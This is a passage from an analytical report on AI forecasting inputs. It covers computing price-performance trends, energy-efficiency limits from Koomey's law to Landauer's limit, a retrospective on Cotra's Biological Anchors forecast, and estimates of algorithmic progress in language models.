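In Epoch AI's 2026 data, which cover almost three years from the start of 2023, average performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew 2.5-fold. Doubling every 0.93 years would have produced almost eightfold growth. The comparison is imperfect because Kurzweil's chart tracks the best machine available, while Epoch AI tracks the chips buyers chose.

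*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), an investor's newer version of the chart, shows computation per dollar growing by a factor of 10^21, with an average doubling time of 1.8 years. Epoch AI's figure for the current doubling time, 1.7 years, is nearly the same. If the doubling time had been shrinking for a century, the current one should be well below the average. The investor recommends planning for another 20 years of the same growth, which would make computing about 1,900 times cheaper.

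The LessWrong author also replied that chips can become cheaper even if they stop getting faster. Nvidia earned $33 billion in operating income on $61 billion of revenue in the year to January 2024, so giving up all of that profit would roughly halve its prices. This would double performance per dollar only once, bringing a milestone forward by one doubling time, about two years at Moore's rate, without changing the later growth rate.

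### Growth with a ceiling

All the dates so far assume that growth continues until the milestone. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* drops this assumption for chip speed. It first fits the 32-bit speed of 1,948 GPUs, without tensor cores, to their number of cores (the units that calculate in parallel) and their process size. Process size is a label in nanometres that manufacturers give to each generation of chips, and it roughly follows transistor size.

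log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU about 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. Combining the two gives a doubling of speed about every 2.4 years.

Epoch AI then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors can't shrink much below the size of a silicon atom, and Epoch AI thought the smallest workable size was probably between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Once shrinking stops, a chip of the same size can gain cores only if each core uses fewer transistors. No GPU in the data used fewer than 600,000 transistors per core, and those common in machine learning used at least 2.4 million. Epoch AI expected the minimum number of transistors per core to lie between these figures.

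It ran the model 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. For the fastest GPUs, the median date was 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. After that, the predicted speed stays flat at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP/s.

AMD's MI325X, released in October 2024, has already passed the bottom of that range. Epoch AI's hardware data put its 32-bit peak at 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which leaves room for another 6.25-fold gain before the top. The following dates use the 2.69-year doubling time that Epoch AI found for the fastest GPUs:

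| Gain over the MI325X | Date without a ceiling | Date with a ceiling of 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Early 2031 | Early 2031 |
| 10-fold | Late 2033 | Never by this route |
| 100-fold | 2042 | Never by this route |

A faster growth rate would bring the fivefold date forward, but chips still wouldn't reach the other two milestones. They would only reach the ceiling sooner, and both milestones are above it. The choice between 1.7, 2 and 2.46 years therefore makes no difference to those two. The same was true in the brain-emulation scenarios where Sandberg's S-curve levelled off too low.

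"By this route" matters because the model limits the speed of one kind of chip, not its price. Even if GPUs stopped at 10^15 FLOP/s, selling them for a sixteenth of the MI325X's price would give a hundredfold gain in price-performance over it. Owners might also keep chips longer once newer ones were no better. Using a chip for six years instead of three doubles the number of operations each dollar of its price buys.

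The model also excludes tensor cores, shorter number formats, chips with stacked layers of transistors, and technologies other than today's transistors. Tensor cores and 16-bit numbers have already delivered a tenfold gain. Stacking could add more, although limits on energy per operation might prevent all the layers from running at once.

Other estimates put the ceiling higher. Epoch AI cites an analysis by the writer Veedrac, which estimated that transistor density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well stacking works. It also cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate that the price of computing would level off after falling about a millionfold, helped by specialised hardware and cheaper production. If Cotra is right, prices can fall a hundredfold from today's level well before they reach the limit, and the late date of 2043 stands. If progress depends on the chips in Epoch AI's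 model and their prices don't fall, the hundredfold milestone is not reached at any of the three rates.

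## Energy per computation and its physical limit

Falling chip prices reduce the cost of computing by less as electricity becomes a larger share of that cost. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI estimate that an Nvidia H100, which cost $30,000 at the time, would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years at full power. If the price fell a hundredfold and power use stayed the same, the chip would cost $300 but its electricity would still cost $3,000, so the total would fall only tenfold. The date when computing becomes much cheaper therefore also depends on how many operations a chip performs per joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second.

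### Koomey's law and its revision

The conventional rate of improvement in computing's energy efficiency comes from Koomey's law, which the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey announced in 2010. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the number of computations a machine could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Their data ran from ENIAC, a vacuum-tube computer of 1946, to the machines of 2009, and computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years over that period.

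"Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing" (2011) forecasts plenty of further progress. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers could in theory become 10^11 times more efficient, and by 2009 they had gained a factor of only about 40,000. The remaining factor of 2.5 million takes 21 doublings, so at 1.57 years per doubling, computers would reach Feynman's limit around 2042.

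But the rate had already slowed. In a 2016 blog post, *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey explains that he had not originally looked at the years after 2000 separately. When he did, he found a doubling time of 2.6 years in the same data. The evidence was thin, since only four of those years had data for more than a few machines, and machines from the same year could differ by a factor of two or three. However, new figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend. At 2.6 years per doubling, the projected date for reaching Feynman's limit moves from 2042 to 2064.

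In a 2016 article for Electronic Design, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD compare the two rates over a decade. They round the doubling times to 1.5 and 2.5 years, which gives a hundredfold gain at the old rate and a 16-fold gain at the new one. With 1.57 and 2.6 years, the gains are 83-fold and 14-fold.

The faster pace ended when Dennard scaling did. Under Dennard scaling, chip makers lowered a transistor's voltage in proportion to its size. The energy of a switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage) times the square of the voltage. Halving a transistor's dimensions halves its capacitance and so halves the energy, while halving the voltage as well cuts the energy to an eighth. In the early 2000s voltages stopped falling at this pace because small transistors at low voltage leak current even when they are off. Ho and colleagues cite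 estimates that leakage grew from 0.01 per cent of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to roughly 10 per cent at 100 nanometres.

A single product line can improve much faster than average. AMD reported in 2020 that its mobile processors had become 31.7 times more efficient since 2014, a doubling every 1.2 years. That figure is for laptops in ordinary use, which run at their peak only 1 to 2 per cent of the time, so much of the saving comes from switching off idle parts. Koomey and Naffziger found a similar difference in servers, whose efficiency doubled every 1.7 years in typical use but every 2.9 years at full load from 2009 to 2016. They expected the typical-use gains to slow as idle power approached zero. Large data centres keep their servers much busier, so the full-load rate is the better guide to AI computing.

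### Measurements on AI chips

Most recent estimates for AI hardware fall between Koomey's two rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the power consumption of Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled only every 15 years, while their 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Together, these figures imply that efficiency doubled about every 1.6 years, almost exactly the original Koomey rate. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost study of AI-generated content, estimates that energy per 16-bit operation falls 31 per cent a year, halving every 1.9 years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the efficiency of the leading AI supercomputers grew 34 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every 2.4 years. Most of that gain came from new chips, and little from better cooling and other data-centre improvements.

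The fastest of these rates probably includes the one-time gain from tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced after the P100. According to *To Store or To Regenerate?*, a trillion 16-bit operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024. Efficiency therefore doubled every 1.2 years from the P100 to the A100 and every 2.6 years from the A100 to the B200. Two chips are weak evidence for a trend, but the later pace matches Koomey's revised rate.

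All these figures divide a chip's peak speed by its rated power. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) does the same for Google's chips, but notes that speed and power measured on real work would be a better basis. *CEO-DC* (2025) comes closer to this by using results from MLPerf, a benchmark that times the training of actual models. By this measure, efficiency doubled every 23 months on average, with a standard deviation of 16 months. It doubled every 10 months for fine-tuning Llama 2, a language model, but only every 69 months for training ResNet, an older image classifier.

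Supercomputers have improved more slowly on 64-bit operations, which scientific simulations need and most AI training doesn't. In *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found that the best machines' efficiency doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023. It has hardly improved since then. The leader of the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by efficiency, reached 72.7 billion FLOP/s per watt in TOP500's November 2024 list and 73.28 billion in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026). The ten most efficient machines were still the same in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

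ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes the lack of new supercomputers to AI companies buying up the latest chips and memory, so this pause doesn't mean that chips have reached a physical limit. A forecaster who fitted a rate to the last two years of the Green500 would still conclude that progress had stopped.

### Dating Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A stored bit may be in either of two states, and erasing it forces it into one fixed state regardless of where it started. This reduces the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it might be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must take up at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin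 this gives:

minimum energy per erased bit = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Physicists first measured the heat released by erasing a bit in 2012. In 2016 another group flipped a magnetic bit using only 44 per cent more energy than the minimum. That minimum is for infinitely slow erasure, and a chip that erases bits quickly has to use more energy.

The most efficient supercomputer, KAIROS in Toulouse, performs 73.28 billion operations per joule, so each takes 1.4 × 10^-11 joules. That is enough energy to erase 4.8 billion bits at Landauer's minimum. To find the number of efficiency doublings left, a forecaster has to assume how many bits an operation erases.

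A simple assumption is that each operation discards about 64 bits, as when a machine multiplies two 64-bit numbers and keeps only the 64-bit result. The minimum energy is then 1.8 × 10^-19 joules per operation, and KAIROS uses 74 million times as much. Closing that gap takes 26.1 doublings of efficiency, or 41 years at 1.57 years per doubling and 68 years at 2.6. Counted from October 2026, efficiency reaches the limit in 2067 in the faster scenario and 2094 in the slower one.

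Real circuits erase far more, because they also discard intermediate results. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very efficient chip would have to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation. They assume that the cost of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, which makes a 64-bit operation 256 times as expensive. If a 4-bit operation takes 300 switches, the geometric mean of their range, and each switch erases one bit, then a 64-bit operation erases about 77,000 bits.

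| Bits erased per operation | Doublings left | Limit reached at 1.57 years | Limit reached at 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.1 | 2077 | 2110 |
| 64 | 26.1 | 2067 | 2094 |
| 77,000 | 15.9 | 2051 | 2068 |

Assuming that each operation erases 77,000 bits instead of 64 brings the projected date for reaching the physical limit forward by 16 years at the fast growth rate and 27 years at the slow one. If each operation erases 64 bits, switching from the slow rate to the fast one also brings the date forward by 27 years. A forecaster who assumes the fast rate and 64 bits could therefore arrive at about the same date, in the late 2060s, as one who assumes the slow rate and 77,000 bits.

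Progress in energy efficiency ends when it reaches the physical limit, so a forecaster who expects slower growth must also expect progress to continue for longer.

### The nearer limit of conventional chips

Conventional chips will probably stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. Nearly all of them use CMOS, a type of circuit that stores information as electric charge and loses most of that energy as heat whenever it switches. Ho and colleagues split the energy of an operation into a cost for switching transistors and a cost for charging the wires between them:

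energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy lost per switch and N is the number of switches, each of which charges one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage.

Landauer's limit affects only Q. A transistor that held its state with the minimum energy would make too many errors, so Ho and colleagues allow 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum. The wires use about four times as much energy as the transistors at the midpoints of the paper's ranges, and their capacitance per unit of length has barely changed since 2007.

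Ho and colleagues combined the ranges by repeatedly drawing random values for each quantity. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Dividing by 16 to allow for longer numbers gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what the H100 achieves. They give even odds that progress in conventional chips will stop before that point. The uncertainty is wide, and they summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold.

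The B200, released in 2024, is already closer to the ceiling than the H100. It uses 0.44 joules per trillion operations, which puts its efficiency about 130 times below the central estimate of the ceiling and leaves seven doublings. Chips would reach that ceiling in about 2035 if efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, or 2042 if it doubles every 2.6 years. The dates would be 2032 and 2037 if the ceiling is only 50 times the H100's efficiency, and 2039 and 2048 if it is 1,000 times.

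Even the 2042 date assumes that chips improve steadily until they reach the limit, and the industry's own roadmap casts doubt on this. The 2022 edition, which Ho and colleagues use for some of their ranges, projects that by 2037 the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres and the voltage will fall from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, these two changes would cut the energy per wire by a factor of only 1.7, less than one of the seven doublings. Designers would have to get most of the rest by using fewer switches per operation, for instance in more specialised chips. Chips may therefore reach the limit later than either date, with much slower progress until then.

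Ho and colleagues calculate that, with chips at the central estimate, a year of the world's energy use at the 2021 level would still power about 10^35 16-bit operations, roughly 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* likewise estimates that the current kind of chip can become about two orders of magnitude more energy-efficient, and that Landauer's limit is about six orders of magnitude away. The last four would require a different kind of hardware. If the starting point is the H100, placing the limit a millionfold away implies that each operation erases about 250 bits.

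### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can calculate without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so they can't be recovered from the output alone. A reversible gate keeps enough extra information to recover its inputs, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy it uses. The extra bits would eventually fill the memory, but the computer can copy the final answer and then run the calculation backwards to clear them without erasing anything.

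Reversible logic saves energy only if the hardware also avoids wasting it. Adiabatic circuits recover most of their energy by charging and discharging their transistors gradually. They have to run more slowly, and Ho and colleagues note that chip makers would need to redesign their devices substantially. Koomey's two rates can't be used to date that change, because both come from machines that lose the energy as heat.

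## The Biological Anchors forecast of 2020

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, which most readers call Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra (2020) tried to account for how much computing it takes to train an AI system, how much developers will spend on it, and how quickly their algorithms will improve. The price of brain-equivalent hardware doesn't measure any of these. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050. By 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI much sooner, and one growth rate explains most of the difference.

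### From brains to a date

Cotra defined transformative AI as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She asked when a developer could afford to train a single model with that effect. In a 2022 summary of the report, Epoch AI calls the answer a soft upper bound on the arrival date of transformative AI, because training one giant model is a brute-force method and somebody might find a cheaper one.

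She began by estimating how many FLOP the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used the human brain as a guide and made six guesses about what it had taken to "train" a brain. These are the anchors:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
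| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network with feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short horizon, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

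Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

The forecast puts most of its weight on the three horizon anchors. Each multiplies the computation a brain-like network performs per second of experience by the seconds of experience it needs. A network with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs more examples. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the network better or worse. Testing a change might take one sentence for a network that answers true-or-false questions, but months for one that plans a research project. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

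She then projected how much compute developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, close to the 2.46 years Epoch AI later measured for graphics chips. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. The compute needed for a fixed result would halve every two to three years, up to a cap that depended on the anchor. If that halving takes 2.5 years, effective compute grows by 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32, or about 2.5-fold a year.

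A rough version of her calculation assumes a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, near the middle of her distribution. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At her rate it would buy four times as much in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would use 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Algorithms would also be four times as efficient by then, making the run equivalent to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is 7.8 orders of magnitude short of the requirement. With effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year, developers would close the gap in 20 years, by 2045. If spending growth drops to 3 per cent a year in 2040, they would close it in about 2048.

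Cotra's full model combined all the anchors and gave a median of 2052, with an 8 per cent chance by 2030 and 78 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Six image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown, whose estimate of a 44-fold efficiency gain is based on six image classifiers: AlexNet and five later networks that each set an efficiency record. The most efficient one matched AlexNet with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half the arithmetic per pass.

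The 16-month halving time for image classification changes little when measured in other ways. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. Counting only those 62 would cut the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold and lengthen the halving time by less than two months. Hernandez and Brown also tried a higher target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, and got a halving time of 17 months.

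They found much faster progress in machine translation, where the compute needed for a fixed result fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. They left open how far any of these rates applied to other tasks. They also thought their method understated progress, because it starts counting only once some system has reached the chosen level. Scaling up older methods to match AlexNet in 2012 might have taken vastly more compute than AlexNet used, and the 44-fold figure excludes that saving.

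Cotra adjusted the rate in the other direction. Researchers could directly optimise image classifiers against a clear benchmark. No transformative model existed to optimise in this way, so improvements would have to carry over from other work. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. A 2013 review of six fields by Katja Grace gave Cotra some support from outside AI. A colleague of Cotra's thought its results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra said there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and expected many readers to disagree with her choice.

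Her reasons were sensible given what she knew. The translation figure came from comparing only two systems, and the later one was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, so the gain between them could easily have been unusually large. But later data put the yearly gain at about threefold, a halving every 7.6 months. A forecaster who had dated the milestone with both of Hernandez and Brown's rates, 16 months and 6 months, would therefore have done better than one who slowed the 16-month rate.

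### What the growth turned out to be

That figure appears in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He relies on John Crox's 2025 report card, which compares the forecasts with measurements by Epoch AI. Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computing were close. She had not allowed for longer training runs, which added to the growth in compute. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to grow by about 30 per cent a year, but it tripled each year.

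With the longer runs included, physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and effective compute 10.7-fold. According to Alexander, Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Chips, money and time alone therefore produced as much growth as she had expected from all three plus better algorithms.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which is twelve orders of magnitude below 10^35. The following waits are illustrative arithmetic, not output from Cotra's model, and they assume constant growth from 2020:

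| Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute, yearly | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | As assumed, 30% a year | 3.6-fold | 21.6 years |
| As measured | As assumed | 4.6-fold | 18.0 years |
| As assumed | Doubling every 16 months | 4.7-fold | 18.0 years |
| As assumed | As measured, tripling yearly | 8.3-fold | 13.1 years |
| As measured | As measured | 10.7-fold | 11.7 years |

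Correcting both inputs shortens the wait by ten years, and correcting the algorithmic rate alone shortens it by eight and a half. Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for less than half of those eight and a half years, because the wait is still 18 years at the unadjusted 16-month rate. The rest comes from using image classification as a guide to the most advanced AI. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found the largest efficiency gains for matching AlexNet, which was an easy task, while harder tasks still had plenty of room for improvement.

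The 3.6-fold figure only roughly approximates Cotra's assumptions, because she expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and growth to slow afterwards. Constant 3.6-fold growth from 2020 would reach 10^35 FLOP in about 2042, a decade before her model's median. The table therefore probably understates how far the measured rates would move her own date.

### Davidson's model and the date of 2030

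In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that extended Cotra's. In his version, AI systems take over a growing share of research tasks, which speeds up further progress in chips and algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Alexander says the feedback from automated research moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

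He also reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with the measured growth rates, but that result also depends on a second change Crox made. The growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from Crox's baseline of 2040 to late 2034.

Crox's other change was to cut the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, and worked forward from there using Davidson's model, in which going from 1 per cent to full automation takes about six orders of magnitude of effective compute. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. His overall estimate of 2030 is a mean across scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035, most of which include some slowing of growth.

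Epoch AI measured the growth rates used in one correction, but the 2.5 per cent used in the other was Crox's own central guess within a range of 1 to 10 per cent. A forecaster who accepts the measured rates but keeps Davidson's original target should expect full automation in 2034 rather than 2030.

### Yudkowsky's case against the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted Cotra's anchors, as he did other brain comparisons. He also expected some new approach to AI to make the compute projections irrelevant. He thought that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so the true date would be earlier than Cotra's.

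Alexander gives Yudkowsky credit for that conclusion but not for the mechanism. Alexander thinks AI has advanced mostly through more compute and steady gains in efficiency, as Cotra assumed. The main departure from this pattern came in 2024, when developers began to get better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander considers this change too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that it improved AI through compute used in answering, which Cotra's model left out because she counted only the compute used in training.

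Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates. This is a good answer to critics who mock the evolution anchor, which assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm. But it only shows that the extreme anchors didn't distort the central estimate, and the middle anchor could still be wrong.

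The model is more sensitive to the choice of horizon than he suggests when he says that it makes little difference compared with twelve orders of magnitude. The short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart. At 3.6-fold annual growth, that is nine years, nearly as much as the effect of the entire correction to the growth rates. At 10.7-fold growth the difference falls to five years, so the choice of target is less important than it was in 2020, but it still matters.

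If effective compute has grown at the faster rate, 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025 without transformative AI appearing. This is some evidence against that anchor, though Cotra had given it a weight of only 5 per cent. At the same rate, developers will reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029.

### A single value for an uncertain rate

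The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that Cotra's elaborate model essentially depended on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since enough decades of cheaper chips would make almost any compute requirement affordable. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law, because AI seems likely to reach the target before chip progress stops. He still considers the objection right in spirit, because Nostalgebraist had noticed that one or two inputs could determine the result and had mentioned in passing how little evidence supported the algorithmic rate.

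Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explained that the model didn't reveal the problem because Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide probability distribution but entered the halving times for prices and algorithms as single values. Her results therefore included her uncertainty about how much compute was needed but hardly any about how fast prices would fall and algorithms improve. Alexander says the model put less than a 10 per cent chance on dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

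Cotra's own sources would have supported a much wider range. They included halving times from 6 months, for translation, to 36 months, at the slow end of Grace's six fields. Combined with Cotra's assumed growth in physical compute, those two rates give waits of 11.5 and 22 years for the same twelve orders of magnitude. The measured algorithmic rate gives 13 years, within that range.

Some readers of the retrospective doubted that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have changed Cotra's answer. They suspected she would have adjusted another input, perhaps without noticing, until the date looked reasonable again. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, says the model's results were close to her overall view at the time. This fits the suspicion, but it would also be true if the model had persuaded her. In the same update she moved her median to 2040 and attributed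 the change mostly to further thought and discussion, not to events, so a reasonable version of the model could evidently have produced an earlier date.

Alexander replied that Cotra had little freedom with this input, because Hernandez and Brown had published essentially the only usable study. He added that even rounding their rate up would have left the forecast far too late. The 18-year wait at the unadjusted rate supports this second point. It doesn't rule out that she adjusted other inputs, and nobody can now check which date she would have accepted if the model had produced 2033.

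### The tournament forecasters

Another group's inputs show what happens when someone keeps Cotra's model but disagrees about the rates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, took the superforecasters' median answers and put them into Cotra's model:

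| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending on it | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of computing prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute needed | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters' most aggressive inputs gave a date of about 2065, and their most conservative gave one after 2100. Spending made the largest difference, followed by the price of computing. The physical compute in the largest run grows tenfold in about four years at Cotra's rates and in about nine years at the superforecasters' rates.

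The superforecasters' prediction of faster algorithmic progress did little to offset this. One likely reason is that the model caps algorithmic gains, so over several decades the result depends increasingly on prices and spending. Hadshar cautions that the algorithmic inputs are hard to compare because the superforecasters answered a question about image classification up to 2030, while Cotra was estimating progress towards a transformative model up to 2100.

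By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates had already exceeded the superforecasters' tournament forecasts for 2024, both for computing per dollar and for the most expensive training run. Cotra's figure for computing per dollar was also too low, though closer. For algorithms, the measured halving time of 7.6 months is shorter than either Cotra or the superforecasters predicted. A range between their two rates would have missed it by a wide margin, even though they had worked separately and disagreed about almost everything else.

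The superforecasters also did not believe the 2090 date. Cotra's model with their inputs gives a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. Most of their doubt was evidently about the model or its compute requirements rather than the growth rates.

### What would count as transformative

Defenders of the 2050 date point out that Cotra was forecasting something more demanding than human-level AI. She defined transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which she took to have made the world economy grow about ten times as fast. AI would therefore have to raise growth from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30 per cent if everyone used it wherever it was profitable. An AI that matched people at most office work might not raise growth that much for years. By this definition, nothing that had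 happened by 2026 showed that a median of 2050 was wrong.

The superforecasters' answers show how much the definition can matter. They gave a 13 per cent chance that AI able to substitute fully for human labour, or to change the economy as profoundly, would exist by 2070. They gave 3.75 per cent for transformative AI, which the institute defined by a year of more than 15 per cent growth in the world economy. Alexander compares Cotra's date with current forecasts of human-level AI, so part of the twenty-year error he describes may come from the difference between the two milestones.

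But the algorithmic rate was too slow regardless of the definition. If transformative AI does arrive around 2050, Cotra's date will be right only because a second error offset this one. Either her compute requirement was too low, or growth later slowed sharply, or the economy took a long time to change after the technology was ready.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, proposed a more modest use for the forecast in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. Nothing has yet ruled out 2050 as a late limit. The early limit now looks weaker, because the model gave only an 8 per cent chance by 2030 and many forecasters now take such early dates seriously.

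Open Philanthropy used forecasts like Biological Anchors to decide what to fund. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, argues that the foundation and its allies reached bad timelines through invalid reasoning, and that those timelines controlled funding. One commenter replied that Cotra's timelines had not obviously aged worse than Yudkowsky's own.

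## How fast AI training becomes more efficient

When Cotra wrote her forecast, almost all the usable evidence on algorithmic efficiency came from six image classifiers. Researchers have since studied hundreds of language models, but they still disagree about how fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls. The estimate is about threefold a year in one study, sixfold in another, and 16- to 60-fold in a third. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models how AI could speed up AI research and reports that published estimates differ more for this rate than for any other input to the model.

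Some of the disagreement arises because "algorithmic progress" can mean three things. Frontier progress is the gain from better methods in the largest training runs of the time. Small-scale progress is the gain for a developer with a small, fixed budget. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing system. A method that helps only very large models adds to frontier progress but not to small-scale progress. Training a small model on a large model's answers reduces the compute needed to catch up but doesn't advance the frontier.

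### Threefold a year, from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. Researchers had tested all of them on the same few collections of text, taken from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The tests measure a model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls in a regular way as models get larger and train on more data, and the study added the passage of time to this relationship:

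loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^a + B / (D × e^(ht))^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. A, B, a and b determine how loss changes with N and D. g and h are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each piece of text more useful.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so efficiency gains in the two multiply. If parameters and text each became twice as useful every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months. The fit gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 5.3.

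The result covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the pre-trained model to follow instructions or reason at length.

The form of the equation is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In the version they chose, better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Predictions were almost as good in versions where the saving depends on scale because the exponents a and b differ or change over time. The data therefore couldn't settle whether the saving depends on scale, which later became an important question.

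A more damaging criticism is that the equation assumes all developers' methods are equally good on any given date, when some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most compute, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, concedes in his review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Parker Whitfill, the economist whose criticism Ho cites, says true growth could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, Ho also widens the interval to between 1.5- and 64-fold a year.

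### Why small experiments find less

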